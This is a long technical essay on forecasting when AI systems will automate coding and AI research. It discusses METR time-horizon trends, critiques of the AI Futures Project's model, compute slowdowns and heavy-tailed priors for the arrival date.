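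One argument that growth must speed up is that a system that does at least as well as people on tasks of every length seems to have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such systems will ever exist, the trend must bend upwards at some point. However, a system that matches people may not have an infinite horizon. METR scores systems on whether they succeed, not on whether they do better than a person would, and people also fail more often as tasks get longer. As long as a system's success rate keeps falling with task length, its horizon is finite, even if it beats every human at every length. Lifland and Jurkovic made this point themselves in a footnote, and added that extremely long horizons would still lend the argument some support. The argument also doesn't show when the trend would bend, so the doubling time could stay constant until the horizon reaches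 R.

Lifland and Jurkovic had a better argument, based on skills. They thought that for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one day to two. A working month is 4.4 doublings longer than a working day, so at their 10% rate, the step at a month should take 37% less progress than the step at a day. titotal doubted this. An amateur can often get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job takes years of experience. AI systems learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. Lifland and Jurkovic shared some of these doubts, since AI systems had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, and each increase in length might require a lot of training on tasks of that length.

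In his reply, Lifland said the argument was much stronger for very long tasks. He thought going from 100 years to 1,000 was likely to be far easier than going from one day to ten, but found the comparison between days and weeks less clear. If he is right, f(t), the curve relating difficulty to task length, flattens out at long lengths. Nguyen and Fithian's estimate of f rises almost evenly from about 30 minutes to about 30 hours, where METR's data end. A fixed 10% rate would make the last doubling in that range only about 60% as hard as the first, so their results don't support that rate there. They provide no evidence either way about tasks that take months or years, where Lifland thinks the argument is strongest.

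The third reason was that doublings had been faster since 2024. titotal objected that a faster recent pace is weak evidence for any particular curve, because growth could have risen once to a new constant rate, or the speed-up could be temporary. By December 2025, Kokotajlo also thought the speed-up probably wasn't superexponential growth. In the AI Futures Project's post on its new model, he pointed out that scores on other benchmarks had started rising faster too, although nobody expects those to grow superexponentially. He thought the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning was the more likely cause.

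Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew a fourth argument. They had noted that companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training, with a reported delay of seven months for GPT-4 and one month for Grok 3, and took this as a sign that the true trend was more superexponential than the charted one. titotal showed that shrinking delays suggest the opposite. If older models had longer delays, dating every model by when it was finished moves them back further than newer ones, so the same progress took longer than it appears to on the chart.

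### The 10% rate and the starting horizon

titotal's strongest criticisms concern the curve itself. The 10% rate was one of the most influential numbers in the model, yet the April 2025 version gave it no uncertainty and no justification. Fitted to METR's data without research speed-ups, the same kind of curve has an 8.4% rate and an infinite horizon before 2030. titotal also fitted a curve on which growth speeds up more gently and never reaches infinity. It has the same number of parameters and fits the data about equally well, but its horizon in 2030 is only a few months. It passes Jurkovic's required horizon in mid-2029 and Lifland's in mid-2031. Two curves that the data cannot tell apart therefore disagree about whether R matters.

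Lifland agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. In May 2025 he made the rate uncertain, which moved the median by only a month. The rate matters more in a single run, where changing it from 10% to 5% adds 14 months at his median R.

The forecast is insensitive to the starting horizon, H0, as well as to R, because the date of the infinite horizon, 10D, does not depend on either. A Reddit user reran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026. In the formula, making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter adds 36 doublings but only eight months.

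Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon so far should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential there. This is a fair answer to the experiment, but it means that the curve can describe only part of the range of task lengths, and the forecaster has to decide where that part begins. To handle this, Lifland's May revision made growth superexponential from the start in 25% of runs and subexponential in 10%. In the rest, growth began as exponential and could become superexponential at a longer horizon. titotal objected that if the start is delayed, the recent speed-up no longer supports superexponential growth, which leaves only the argument from skills. That is correct, but the skills argument is also the only one that gives any indication of the horizon at which superexponential growth should begin.

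### Research speed-ups

The curves above don't include the help that AI systems give to AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic added it separately to all three shapes, so even the runs they called exponential were superexponential in calendar time. They later agreed with titotal that they should have explained this more clearly.

In Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation, half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and AI can speed up only the algorithmic half. If AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by m, overall progress runs at (1 + m)/2 times the 2024 pace. Lifland's median estimate of m when a superhuman coder arrives was 8.5, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's median was 5.5.

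Before then, m depends on p, the fraction of the distance to the milestone already covered. If m is 1.1 at the start, the intended formula was

m = 1 + 0.1 × 75^p,

which makes the *added* speed, m − 1, grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. The code instead made m itself grow exponentially from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the milestone, the intended value was 1.87 and the code produced 3.06.

Adding up the calendar time spent on each small part of the distance gives the effect on the date. The wait is 65% as long as it would be without speed-ups under the intended formula, and 52% as long under the faulty one. The table applies these factors to Lifland's median R.

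| Curve | No speed-ups | Intended formula | Formula in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 73 months | 48 months | 38 months |
| 10% less time per doubling | 37 months | 24 months | 19 months |

In the exponential case, the error shortens the wait by nine months, which matches the effect on the median that Lifland and Jurkovic reported when they disclosed the error. The factors are the same for every R because m depends on the fraction of the distance covered, not on the horizon. Speed-ups therefore narrow the interval in proportion to the wait, whereas the 10% curve brings the interval's late end forward much more than its early end.

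titotal tested the original formula by running it backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Part of this mismatch comes from the coding error, since a formula in which m keeps shrinking by a fixed proportion eventually puts past research below its unaided speed. The intended version cannot fall below 1.

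The AI Futures Project rejected most of titotal's criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the model bad. But modelling changes can shift a forecast substantially. Lifland's May revision moved the median of his time-horizon forecast by 18 months. That is about two-thirds of the shift that Lifland and Jurkovic's 79-fold disagreement about R produces in the hand calculation.

### The AI Futures Model

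In the model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, the horizon now depends on effective compute instead of directly on the date. Effective compute grows with spending on chips and with better algorithms, which depend on human researchers, AI assistance and computing power for experiments. The horizon could therefore grow faster if each doubling needs less effective compute than the last, or if AI speeds up the research that produces effective compute. It could grow more slowly if investment and chip supply stop growing so fast.

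With Lifland's median inputs, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old model. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to smaller research speed-ups before full automation, and about one year each to updated parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments.

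Part of the change in research speed-ups comes from diminishing returns. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast. In the new model, ideas get harder to find, so the same doubling speeds up progress less over time. The rest of the change comes from a lower estimate of how much AI helps before the milestone. Half of that reduction is due to the coding error, and half to a change of judgment.

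The separation made the shape of the curve easier to study, and the shape still mattered as much as before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the AI Futures Model's "doubling difficulty growth factor" alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The factor sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the one before, and a value of 1 means constant difficulty. A commenter who set it to 1 got an automated coder in 2042. Kokotajlo made the same change with his own inputs and got 2034, five years later than with his superexponential curve. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, he got 2030.

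These dates differ so much because both R and D have their full effect again when difficulty is constant, and the forecasts used different values for each. Kokotajlo was right to hesitate over keeping his R when he changed the curve. Someone who expects very long tasks to be barely harder than long ones can set R at a century with little effect on the forecast date, and would probably choose a lower R after giving up that expectation.

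METR responded by building a simpler model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not depend on the time horizon. Observed speed-ups in coding may also rule out some of the later dates. If AI makes programmers noticeably faster in 2026 but did not before 2025, the share of coding that AI can do must be rising steeply, which is hard to reconcile with an automated coder arriving as late as 2049.

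### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project called its dependence on time horizons a huge weakness, because it was unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon is enough. The project added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

The group's preferred method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

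The curve's shape matters much less with so few doublings left. Making each one 10% shorter saves only three months, compared with 36 in the April 2025 calculation. The threshold also matters less. The full model's median for uplift at the milestone is 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months.

Most of the uncertainty is then about the starting value. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as a rough lower bound. This was the low end of METR's results from a study of programmers, though METR thought selection had biased those results downwards. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave estimates with a geometric mean of 4.

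| Present uplift | Doublings needed to reach 20 | Wait at 5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 months |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 months |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 months |

The estimated growth rate also depends on these surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and the earlier figure came from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

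The second new method fits the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each 15-point increase in the index has accompanied a tenfold rise in revenue. The method also uses a guess at the revenue of a company that has just built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

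Each forecaster combines the three methods, with the most weight on uplift. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share a model of how effective compute grows. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. The group acknowledged that its members might have chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

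The update also stopped double counting AI's contribution to progress. Earlier versions assumed that people alone were producing today's progress, then added AI's contribution to future growth. The measured growth of horizons already includes some of AI's contribution, so the forecast dates were too early.

### When compute growth slows

Growth could also slow down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive how much a slowdown in computing power would delay a given horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research,

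dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where E is the computing power used for experiments, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. That rate stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E. When training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, effective compute therefore grows at (1 + λ/β) × g.

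If a 1% rise in effective compute always raises the horizon by the same percentage, ε, then

growth rate of the horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, which doubles D.

The claim that ε is constant needs evidence. Whitfill and colleagues infer it from the steady growth of both horizons and compute from 2019 to 2025. They also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are the same and only the compute varies. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. They do not consider this decisive, because it rests on two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

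One illustrative forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth continues at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. Under this forecast, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of their doublings come after the slowdown. If growth falls to a fraction s of its old rate after t_s months, a milestone that would otherwise take nD months is late by

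delay = (1/s − 1) × (nD − t_s),

provided nD is longer than t_s. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, and growth halves after two years. A 167-hour horizon arrives on time, a 20,000-hour horizon arrives 17 months late, and Lifland's upper value of 1,200 years arrives 45 months late. A slowdown therefore stretches the late end of the interval, the reverse of what the 10% curve does.

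The four-year delay for one-month AI also appears out of date under the formula, because it is based on a seven-month doubling time. With METR's later estimate of 131 days, a horizon of 16 hours grows to 167 hours in 15 months, so most or all of the growth would happen before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would still delay milestones with a much longer R, and the delay would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. Allowing for that flattening raised the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

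The larger dispute is over whether research labour limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experiments do, which rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers would make a larger difference, because their number could grow much faster than that of human staff. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until a software-only singularity begins. The AI Futures Model includes both experiments and AI labour. Which of the two limits progress is one of the main questions in choosing between a curve that bends up and one that bends down.

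Neither model forecasts deliberate slowdowns. Since the 2026 update, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its dates that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Someone forecasting when a milestone will actually arrive has to add the possible length of any pause to those dates.

### Weighting the curves

A forecaster who is unsure about the shape can give each curve a weight and combine the results in a *mixture*. If the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, then

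P(T ≤ t) = w₁ × P₁(T ≤ t) + w₂ × P₂(T ≤ t) + w₃ × P₃(T ≤ t),

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities under each curve. In a simulation, this means drawing a shape at random at the start of each run.

In April 2025, Lifland gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential and 10% to subexponential. With his distribution for R, D fixed at 4.5 months and no research speed-ups, the mixture has two peaks. The superexponential runs cluster just before the horizon becomes infinite, with a sharp peak at 39 months. The exponential runs form a much lower and wider peak around 73 months. Between the peaks, just after 45 months, the probability per month is about half as high as at the second peak.

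The median is near the edge of this gap, which makes it sensitive to the weights.

| Superexponential / exponential / subexponential | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 55% / 35% / 10% | 40 months |
| 45% / 45% / 10% | 43 months |
| 35% / 55% / 10% | 58 months |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from superexponential to exponential growth delays the median by more than a year, while moving ten points the other way brings it forward by less than three months. A forecaster with a two-peaked distribution should report the date under each growth curve and the probability given to each curve, because the median alone would hide this difference.

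Averaging the curves instead of the probabilities would also hide the gap. A rate of 5%, halfway between constant doublings and the 10% curve, gives a wait of 51 months at Lifland's median R. Neither of the curves he considered most likely puts much probability near that date.

A mixture has two peaks only if the dates forecast under each growth shape differ by more than the uncertainty within each shape. For two normal distributions with equal weights and equal standard deviations, the means must be more than two standard deviations apart. Letting D vary from 2.5 to 9 months spreads the superexponential dates so widely that the two peaks merge into one with a long right tail, and the chart no longer shows how much the forecast depends on shape.

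The weights should describe growth only between H0 and R, so someone certain that horizons will eventually become infinite can still give exponential growth a high weight if R is only a month. It will take a while to tell from data which curve is right. Starting from 15 minutes with D at 4.5 months, the exponential curve reaches 95 minutes after a year and the 10% curve reaches 115, a difference well within METR's usual error of a factor of two. After two years they reach 10 and 38 hours, but by then the faster curve has passed the range in which METR trusts its measurements. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would stop measuring horizons by 2027, which is just when the measurements might show which curve was right.

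A mixture also gives no probability to growth shapes left out of it. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters behind the 2026 update, adjusted for this by hand. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60% and 80% because he felt they were too high.

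## Which assumptions give the date a heavy tail

When Halstead cut his probability of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, he roughly doubled his probability of a later date. Forecasters have little evidence about dates that far out, so their probabilities for those dates depend mostly on the family of distributions they choose for R and D. This choice is part of a *prior*, the distribution someone gives a quantity before seeing direct evidence about it.

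R is an amount of human work, which people sometimes underestimate by a large factor, so forecasters usually give it a *heavy-tailed* prior, one in which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. But R enters the formula only as a logarithm, so even an extreme tail in R usually adds months or years to the date, while a small chance that growth nearly stops can add centuries.

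### How far off estimates of work are

For software, the usual measure of error is the ratio of actual to estimated time. Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, found that this ratio was lognormal for projects at Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston, and that its spread hardly narrowed as projects went on. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, report that Little's 106 projects took, on average, twice as long as estimated, and that the worst overran by nearly 700%. Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, also found that the times of individual activities within projects were lognormal. Those times were usually correlated, so long and short activities cancel out less than they would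 if they were independent.

These Are Systems' *Task estimation* describes an unnamed company where the ratio of actual to estimated time had the same lognormal distribution for tasks estimated at 2, 5 and 13 hours. The median task took as long as estimated, and the natural logarithm of the ratio had a standard deviation of 1. On those figures, 80% of tasks take between 0.28 and 3.6 times the estimate, and the average is 1.6 times. The company's data are unpublished, so this is weak evidence on its own.

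With this lognormal, the longer a task is overdue, the more time it still needs on average. A three-day task takes 4.9 days on average. If it is unfinished after three days, it needs another 5.3 on average, and if it is unfinished after six, another 6.6. *Why do overdue tasks take still a long time to finish* explains that an easy version of the task would already be finished, so the versions that remain possible are the hard ones.

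### From an unknown variance to a Student t distribution

Some tasks are much less predictable than others, so one standard deviation may not suit them all. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, built this into a model. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio for each task is normal with mean zero, but its variance differs between tasks and follows an inverse gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown variance. Averaging over the possible variances then gives a *Student t distribution* for the logarithm. (Bernhardsson applies the inverse gamma to the standard deviation, but the result requires it for the variance.)

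A Student t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has much heavier tails. Its density at a large distance x from the centre falls as x^(−(ν+1)), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The mean ratio is the average of e^x over this distribution. Since e^x grows faster than any power of x shrinks, this average is infinite for every ν.

Bernhardsson fitted this model to a public dataset and got a median ratio of 1, a 99th percentile of 32 and a 99.99th percentile of 55 million. Those figures imply about three degrees of freedom. The data had a median ratio of 1 and a mean of 1.81. He suggested that the extreme values represent tasks that are essentially impossible.

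The data came from Software in Partnership (SiP), a British maker of insurance systems. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) describes 10,266 task estimates that 22 developers made between 2004 and 2014. The dataset contains about one task beyond the 99.99th percentile, which is too few to confirm a ratio of 55 million. Bernhardsson also left out tasks with estimates of seven hours or less when he fitted the curve.

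*Why do overdue tasks take still a long time to finish* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same dataset, that its right tail is lighter than a lognormal's, and suggests this is because teams step in when a task runs far over. Jones and Cullum similarly report that when a client wanted a large piece of work, SiP often cancelled the original task and replaced it with several smaller ones that it could estimate better. The tail of the SiP data therefore partly reflects how the company managed its work.

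The estimates also erred in opposite directions for short and long tasks, although the median ratio was 1. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, while tasks estimated at 100 hours took 63.

### A power law for IT projects

Flyvbjerg and colleagues assembled a much larger set of whole projects. They had 5,392 IT projects from companies and US government agencies, of which 4,677 had both an estimated and an actual cost. The median ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8, almost the same as in the SiP data. The upper tail, however, followed a power law, as in a Pareto distribution:

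P(ratio > r) = (r_min / r)^a, for r above r_min.

A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if a is above 1, and the variance only if a is above 2.

| Overrun | Projects | Tail starts at a ratio of | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 1.3 |
| Effort | 158 | 1.49 | 1.6 |
| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 | 2.3 |

With an exponent of 1.3 (Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the exponent of the density, which is higher by one), one in eight projects that cost more than twice their estimate will cost more than ten times as much as estimated. Statistical tests rejected a lognormal tail but not a power law. Above a ratio of 10, the observed tail was heavier than the fitted one, and for some cut-offs the exponent fell below 1.

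The sample leaves out terminated projects, which were probably among the worst, so it may make the tail look thinner than it is. Small projects could have the opposite effect, because a tiny estimate makes a huge ratio easier to reach. The largest ratio, about 280, came from a job with a budget of $1,500 that cost $425,000. To check for this effect, Flyvbjerg and colleagues split the projects into three groups by size, and all three had similar tails.

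Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed that overruns on IT projects have power-law tails because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. In their simulation of a 300-part project, one random part overran and passed its overrun to every part that depended on it. Across 5,000 runs, the total overruns had a power-law tail. The simulation shows that dependencies can produce such a tail, but the researchers chose the dependencies themselves, including one part linked to 75 others.

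These studies support a skewed prior for R with a long upper tail, but they are a poor guide to how wide it should be. If the natural logarithm of a developer's ratio has a standard deviation of 1, that is equivalent to 1.4 doublings. Lifland's prior for R has a standard deviation of 5.4 doublings, because he was estimating the requirement for something nobody had built, not the time a familiar kind of task would take.

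### What the logarithm does to the tail of R

If R is lognormal, n is normal, and a normal distribution has thin tails. If R is Pareto with minimum R_min and exponent a, the probability that it is more than k doublings above the minimum is

P(R > 2^k × R_min) = 2^(−ak) = e^(−(a ln 2)k).

The number of doublings beyond the minimum has an exponential distribution with mean 1/(a ln 2). If a = 0.5, R has a much heavier tail than Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for any kind of overrun, and it has no finite mean. But the number of doublings averages only 2.9, and its 90th percentile is 6.6. At four months per doubling, those are delays of about 12 and 27 months.

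The 90th percentile of R is 100 times the minimum, and the 99th is 10,000 times the minimum. Each tenfold drop in tail probability therefore multiplies the required horizon by 100 but adds only 27 months to the wait.

With a Pareto prior, a forecaster should also keep expecting 2.9 more doublings once the horizon has passed R_min, however many go by without the milestone. This is because the number of doublings needed beyond R_min is exponentially distributed, and the exponential distribution is memoryless. With a lognormal prior, the expected number remaining falls with each doubling that passes.

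Under the Student t model, n has a heavy tail because it follows a Student t distribution. If errors in R were like Bernhardsson's fitted ratios, the 99th percentile of n would be 5 doublings above its median, and the 99.99th would be 26 above. At four months per doubling, the delays would be 20 months and just under nine years, even though R has an infinite mean.

All of this assumes exponential growth. Superexponential growth would compress the tail further, and subexponential growth would stretch it.

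### What slow growth does to the tail

Let g be the growth rate in doublings per year, which is 12/D with D in months. The wait is then T = n/g, which grows without limit as g approaches zero.

Suppose the prior for g has some density f(0) at zero. For a long wait t and a fixed n,

P(T > t) = P(g < n/t) ≈ f(0) × n/t,

plus the probability that g is zero or negative, if the prior allows it. The mean wait is the area under P(T > t), and the area under 1/t is infinite. Any prior with positive density at zero growth therefore gives T an infinite mean.

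For example, if 12.3 doublings remain and g is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5 doublings a year, the median wait is about five years. But there is a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 25 years and a 1% chance that it exceeds 246. Each tenfold drop in probability multiplies the wait by ten, whereas with the Pareto prior on R it added a fixed number of months.

A lognormal prior on D avoids the infinite mean because it also makes g lognormal, and a lognormal density falls to zero faster than any power of g as g approaches zero. This effectively rules out stagnation, which a normal prior on g allows. The table compares the two priors after matching both to Lifland and Jurkovic's interval for D of 2.5 to 9 months. Both calculations use Lifland's median of 20,000 hours for R and the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, 4 hours, for H0, which leaves 12.3 doublings.

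| Percentile of the wait | Lognormal D | Normal g |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 31 months | 31 months |
| 50th | 58 months | 48 months |
| 90th | 111 months | 111 months |
| 95th | 133 months | 175 months |
| 98th | 163 months | 510 months |
| 99th | 186 months | never |

The two priors give the same 80% interval but differ greatly in their tails. The lognormal gives a 0.06% chance that the doubling time exceeds two years, and the normal gives 2.9%, about 50 times as much. The median doubling time is 4.7 months under the lognormal and 3.9 months under the normal. Lifland and Jurkovic's stated median of 4.5 months lies between them.

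Neither tail is very convincing. The lognormal prior makes a doubling time of two years a one-in-1,700 event, which is too unlikely for a trend with only a few years of data. The normal prior gives a 1.2% chance that growth is zero or negative, but the forecaster never chose that number, which results from fitting a symmetric curve to two percentiles. Negative growth also makes little sense for the best system available, since a worse new model does not remove the old one. A clearer approach is to use the lognormal for continued growth and set the probability of stagnation by hand.

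### When the interval for a date has no upper end

If a fitted trend is y = α + βx, it reaches a target y0 at the date x0 = (y0 − α)/β, a ratio in which both α and β are estimated with error. The statistician Edgar Fieller worked out what happens to a confidence interval for a ratio when the denominator, here the slope β, might be zero. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, calls estimating x0 inverse prediction and uses it as an example of a problem that needs Fieller's method.

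The method tests every possible wait T and keeps those the data do not contradict. Let g and n now stand for the estimated growth rate and number of doublings, with standard errors s_g and s_n. If the two errors are independent, a wait T stays in the interval when

|n − gT| ≤ q × √(s_n² + s_g²T²),

where q is 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval, or slightly more when the standard errors come from a small sample. The left side is the distance between the target and the fitted line at time T, and the right side is the error that the data allow. For very long waits, the left side grows as gT and the right side as q × s_g × T. The test therefore excludes distant dates only if g is larger than q × s_g, which means that the interval for the growth rate must not include zero. Otherwise every sufficiently late date passes, and the interval for T has no upper end.

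von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, prove that Fieller's sets have exactly the stated coverage for normally distributed data. They distinguish three cases. The set is an ordinary interval if the denominator is clearly different from zero. If it is not, the set either leaves out only a middle range of values or, when the numerator could be zero too, includes every number.

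Two common shortcuts hide the problem by always giving a finite interval. They are the delta method, which treats the ratio as approximately linear, and the ordinary bootstrap. Franz cites a theorem that any method limited to finite intervals may fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence. Publishing a date only when the interval is finite has the same effect. A ratio with a normally distributed denominator also has no mean or variance, so a simulated average date would never converge, however many runs the forecaster made.

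A growth rate near zero is not a practical concern for METR's main trend, because the 2025 interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, corresponds to 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year. It is a concern for OpenAI's internal work, where the 80% horizon had a doubling time of 19 months in the earlier calculation, or roughly 0.63 doublings a year. If a typical yearly shock is one doubling, seven months of data give that rate a standard error of 1.3, so its 80% interval runs from about −1.0 to 2.3 doublings a year and includes zero.

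With R at 1,000 hours of real coding, 11.9 doublings remain. Extrapolating this series gave a wait of 18 years, but the interval for the wait starts at about five years and has no upper limit.

### The probability of never

A milestone might never arrive, and a smooth curve over dates is a poor way to express that. The alternative is to set aside a probability p for never and spread the rest over dates:

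P(T ≤ t) = (1 − p) × F(t),

where F is the distribution of dates if the milestone does arrive.

A small p barely changes the median but moves the upper end of the interval much later. In the lognormal column of the last table, the median is 58 months and the 90th percentile is 111. If p is 5%, the median rises to 60 months and the 90th percentile to 131. If p is 9%, the 90th percentile is 183 months. Once p, the probability of "never", reaches 10%, an 80% interval has no finite upper end, because at least a tenth of the probability lies beyond every date.

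Automation might never happen, for reasons too different for one growth curve to represent. Horizons might stop growing before they reach R. A government might ban the work, or a catastrophe might end it. The AI Futures Project also doubted whether any finite horizon is enough for an automated coder. If none is, the formula would never give a date, although the coder might still arrive through some ability that time horizons do not measure.

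Lifland and Jurkovic excluded several of these possibilities by assuming no large-scale catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no major disruption of supply chains. Lifland's overall interval, which adjusted for factors outside the models, originally ended in 2050. Four days after publication he changed the end to "after 2050", which avoids specifying how the remaining 10% of probability is divided between very late dates and never.

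Data on past projects usually leave out the failures, so they don't help in choosing p. Shape of Code's *multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) notes that the public Landmark data contain 882 estimates for 121 completed projects and no cancelled ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data included no terminated projects either. A distribution fitted to finished projects describes F, and the forecaster has to estimate p from other evidence.

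### Priors that use only elapsed time

Some priors depend only on how long people have tried without success. They are too crude to replace a trend, but they can help estimate the far tail if the trend breaks.

The oldest is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by considering every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After N years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2), and the chance of at least m more years without success is

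P(T ≥ m) = (N + 1)/(N + 1 + m).

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula in 1993 from a different assumption. He assumed that the present is a random moment in the whole period before an event, so the fraction of that period already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If N years have already passed, the chance that the event is more than m years away is N/(N + m).

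Tom Davidson objected in 2021 that Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for something as hard as artificial general intelligence. His *semi-informative priors* start from a more plausible first-year chance, such as 1 in 300, and update on failure in the same way. With that starting value, after N years without success, the chance of at least m more years without success is (N + 299)/(N + 299 + m).

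The table gives the wait in years from the end of 2026. The starting points are 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field, and 2019, when METR's trend begins.

| Prior | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, from 1956 | 8 | 71 | 639 |
| Gott, from 1956 | 8 | 70 | 630 |
| 1 in 300 in the first year, from 1956 | 41 | 369 | 3,321 |
| Laplace, from 2019 | 1 | 8 | 72 |

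The results depend mainly on when the count starts and on the chance assumed for the first year, and neither can be determined from the record of failures. Davidson also counted trials by research effort and computing power instead of calendar years. This gives earlier dates, because both have grown quickly.

The expected wait is infinite under all these priors, for the same reason that it is when the growth rate may be close to zero. The wait is roughly one divided by the yearly chance of success, and the priors give positive density to a chance of zero.

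A forecaster can account for the far tail by giving a rule such as Laplace's a small weight in a mixture. If the lognormal forecast with a median of 58 months gets 90% of the weight and Laplace's rule starting from 1956 gets 10%, the median rises only to 62 months. The 90th percentile rises from 111 months to 166, and the 95th from 11 years to 71. How much the forecaster trusts the trend, which determines the 10% weight, therefore affects the late percentiles more than the details of the trend do.

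### Choosing a prior and testing it

The following procedure shows which parts of a forecast depend on the choice of family.

1. Ask for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of R and of D, in those terms. Asking for "an estimate" gives answers that mean different things. When Jørgensen, in *Communication of software cost estimates*, asked 423 software developers what they had meant by their effort estimates, 37% chose the time needed if few or no serious problems arose, 27% the most likely time and only 5% the median.
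2. Ask separately for the probability that the milestone never arrives, and for the reasons.
3. Fit a distribution to each set of three percentiles and calculate the 1st and 99th percentiles it implies. State them in plain units and ask whether they are believable.
4. Fit a different family to the same percentiles and run the simulation again.
5. Compare the results. If a percentile of the date moves a lot, it depends on the family, not on anything the forecaster knows.

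Step 3 reveals problems at both ends of Lifland's lognormal for R, which has a 1st percentile of 3.4 hours and a 99th of 59,000 working years. Claude Mythos Preview already has an 80% horizon of 4 hours without being a superhuman coder, so the forecaster should remove the lowest 1% of the prior. The 99th percentile is hard to interpret as the length of any task. For D, the implied range of 1.5 to 15 months leaves little room for a slowdown.

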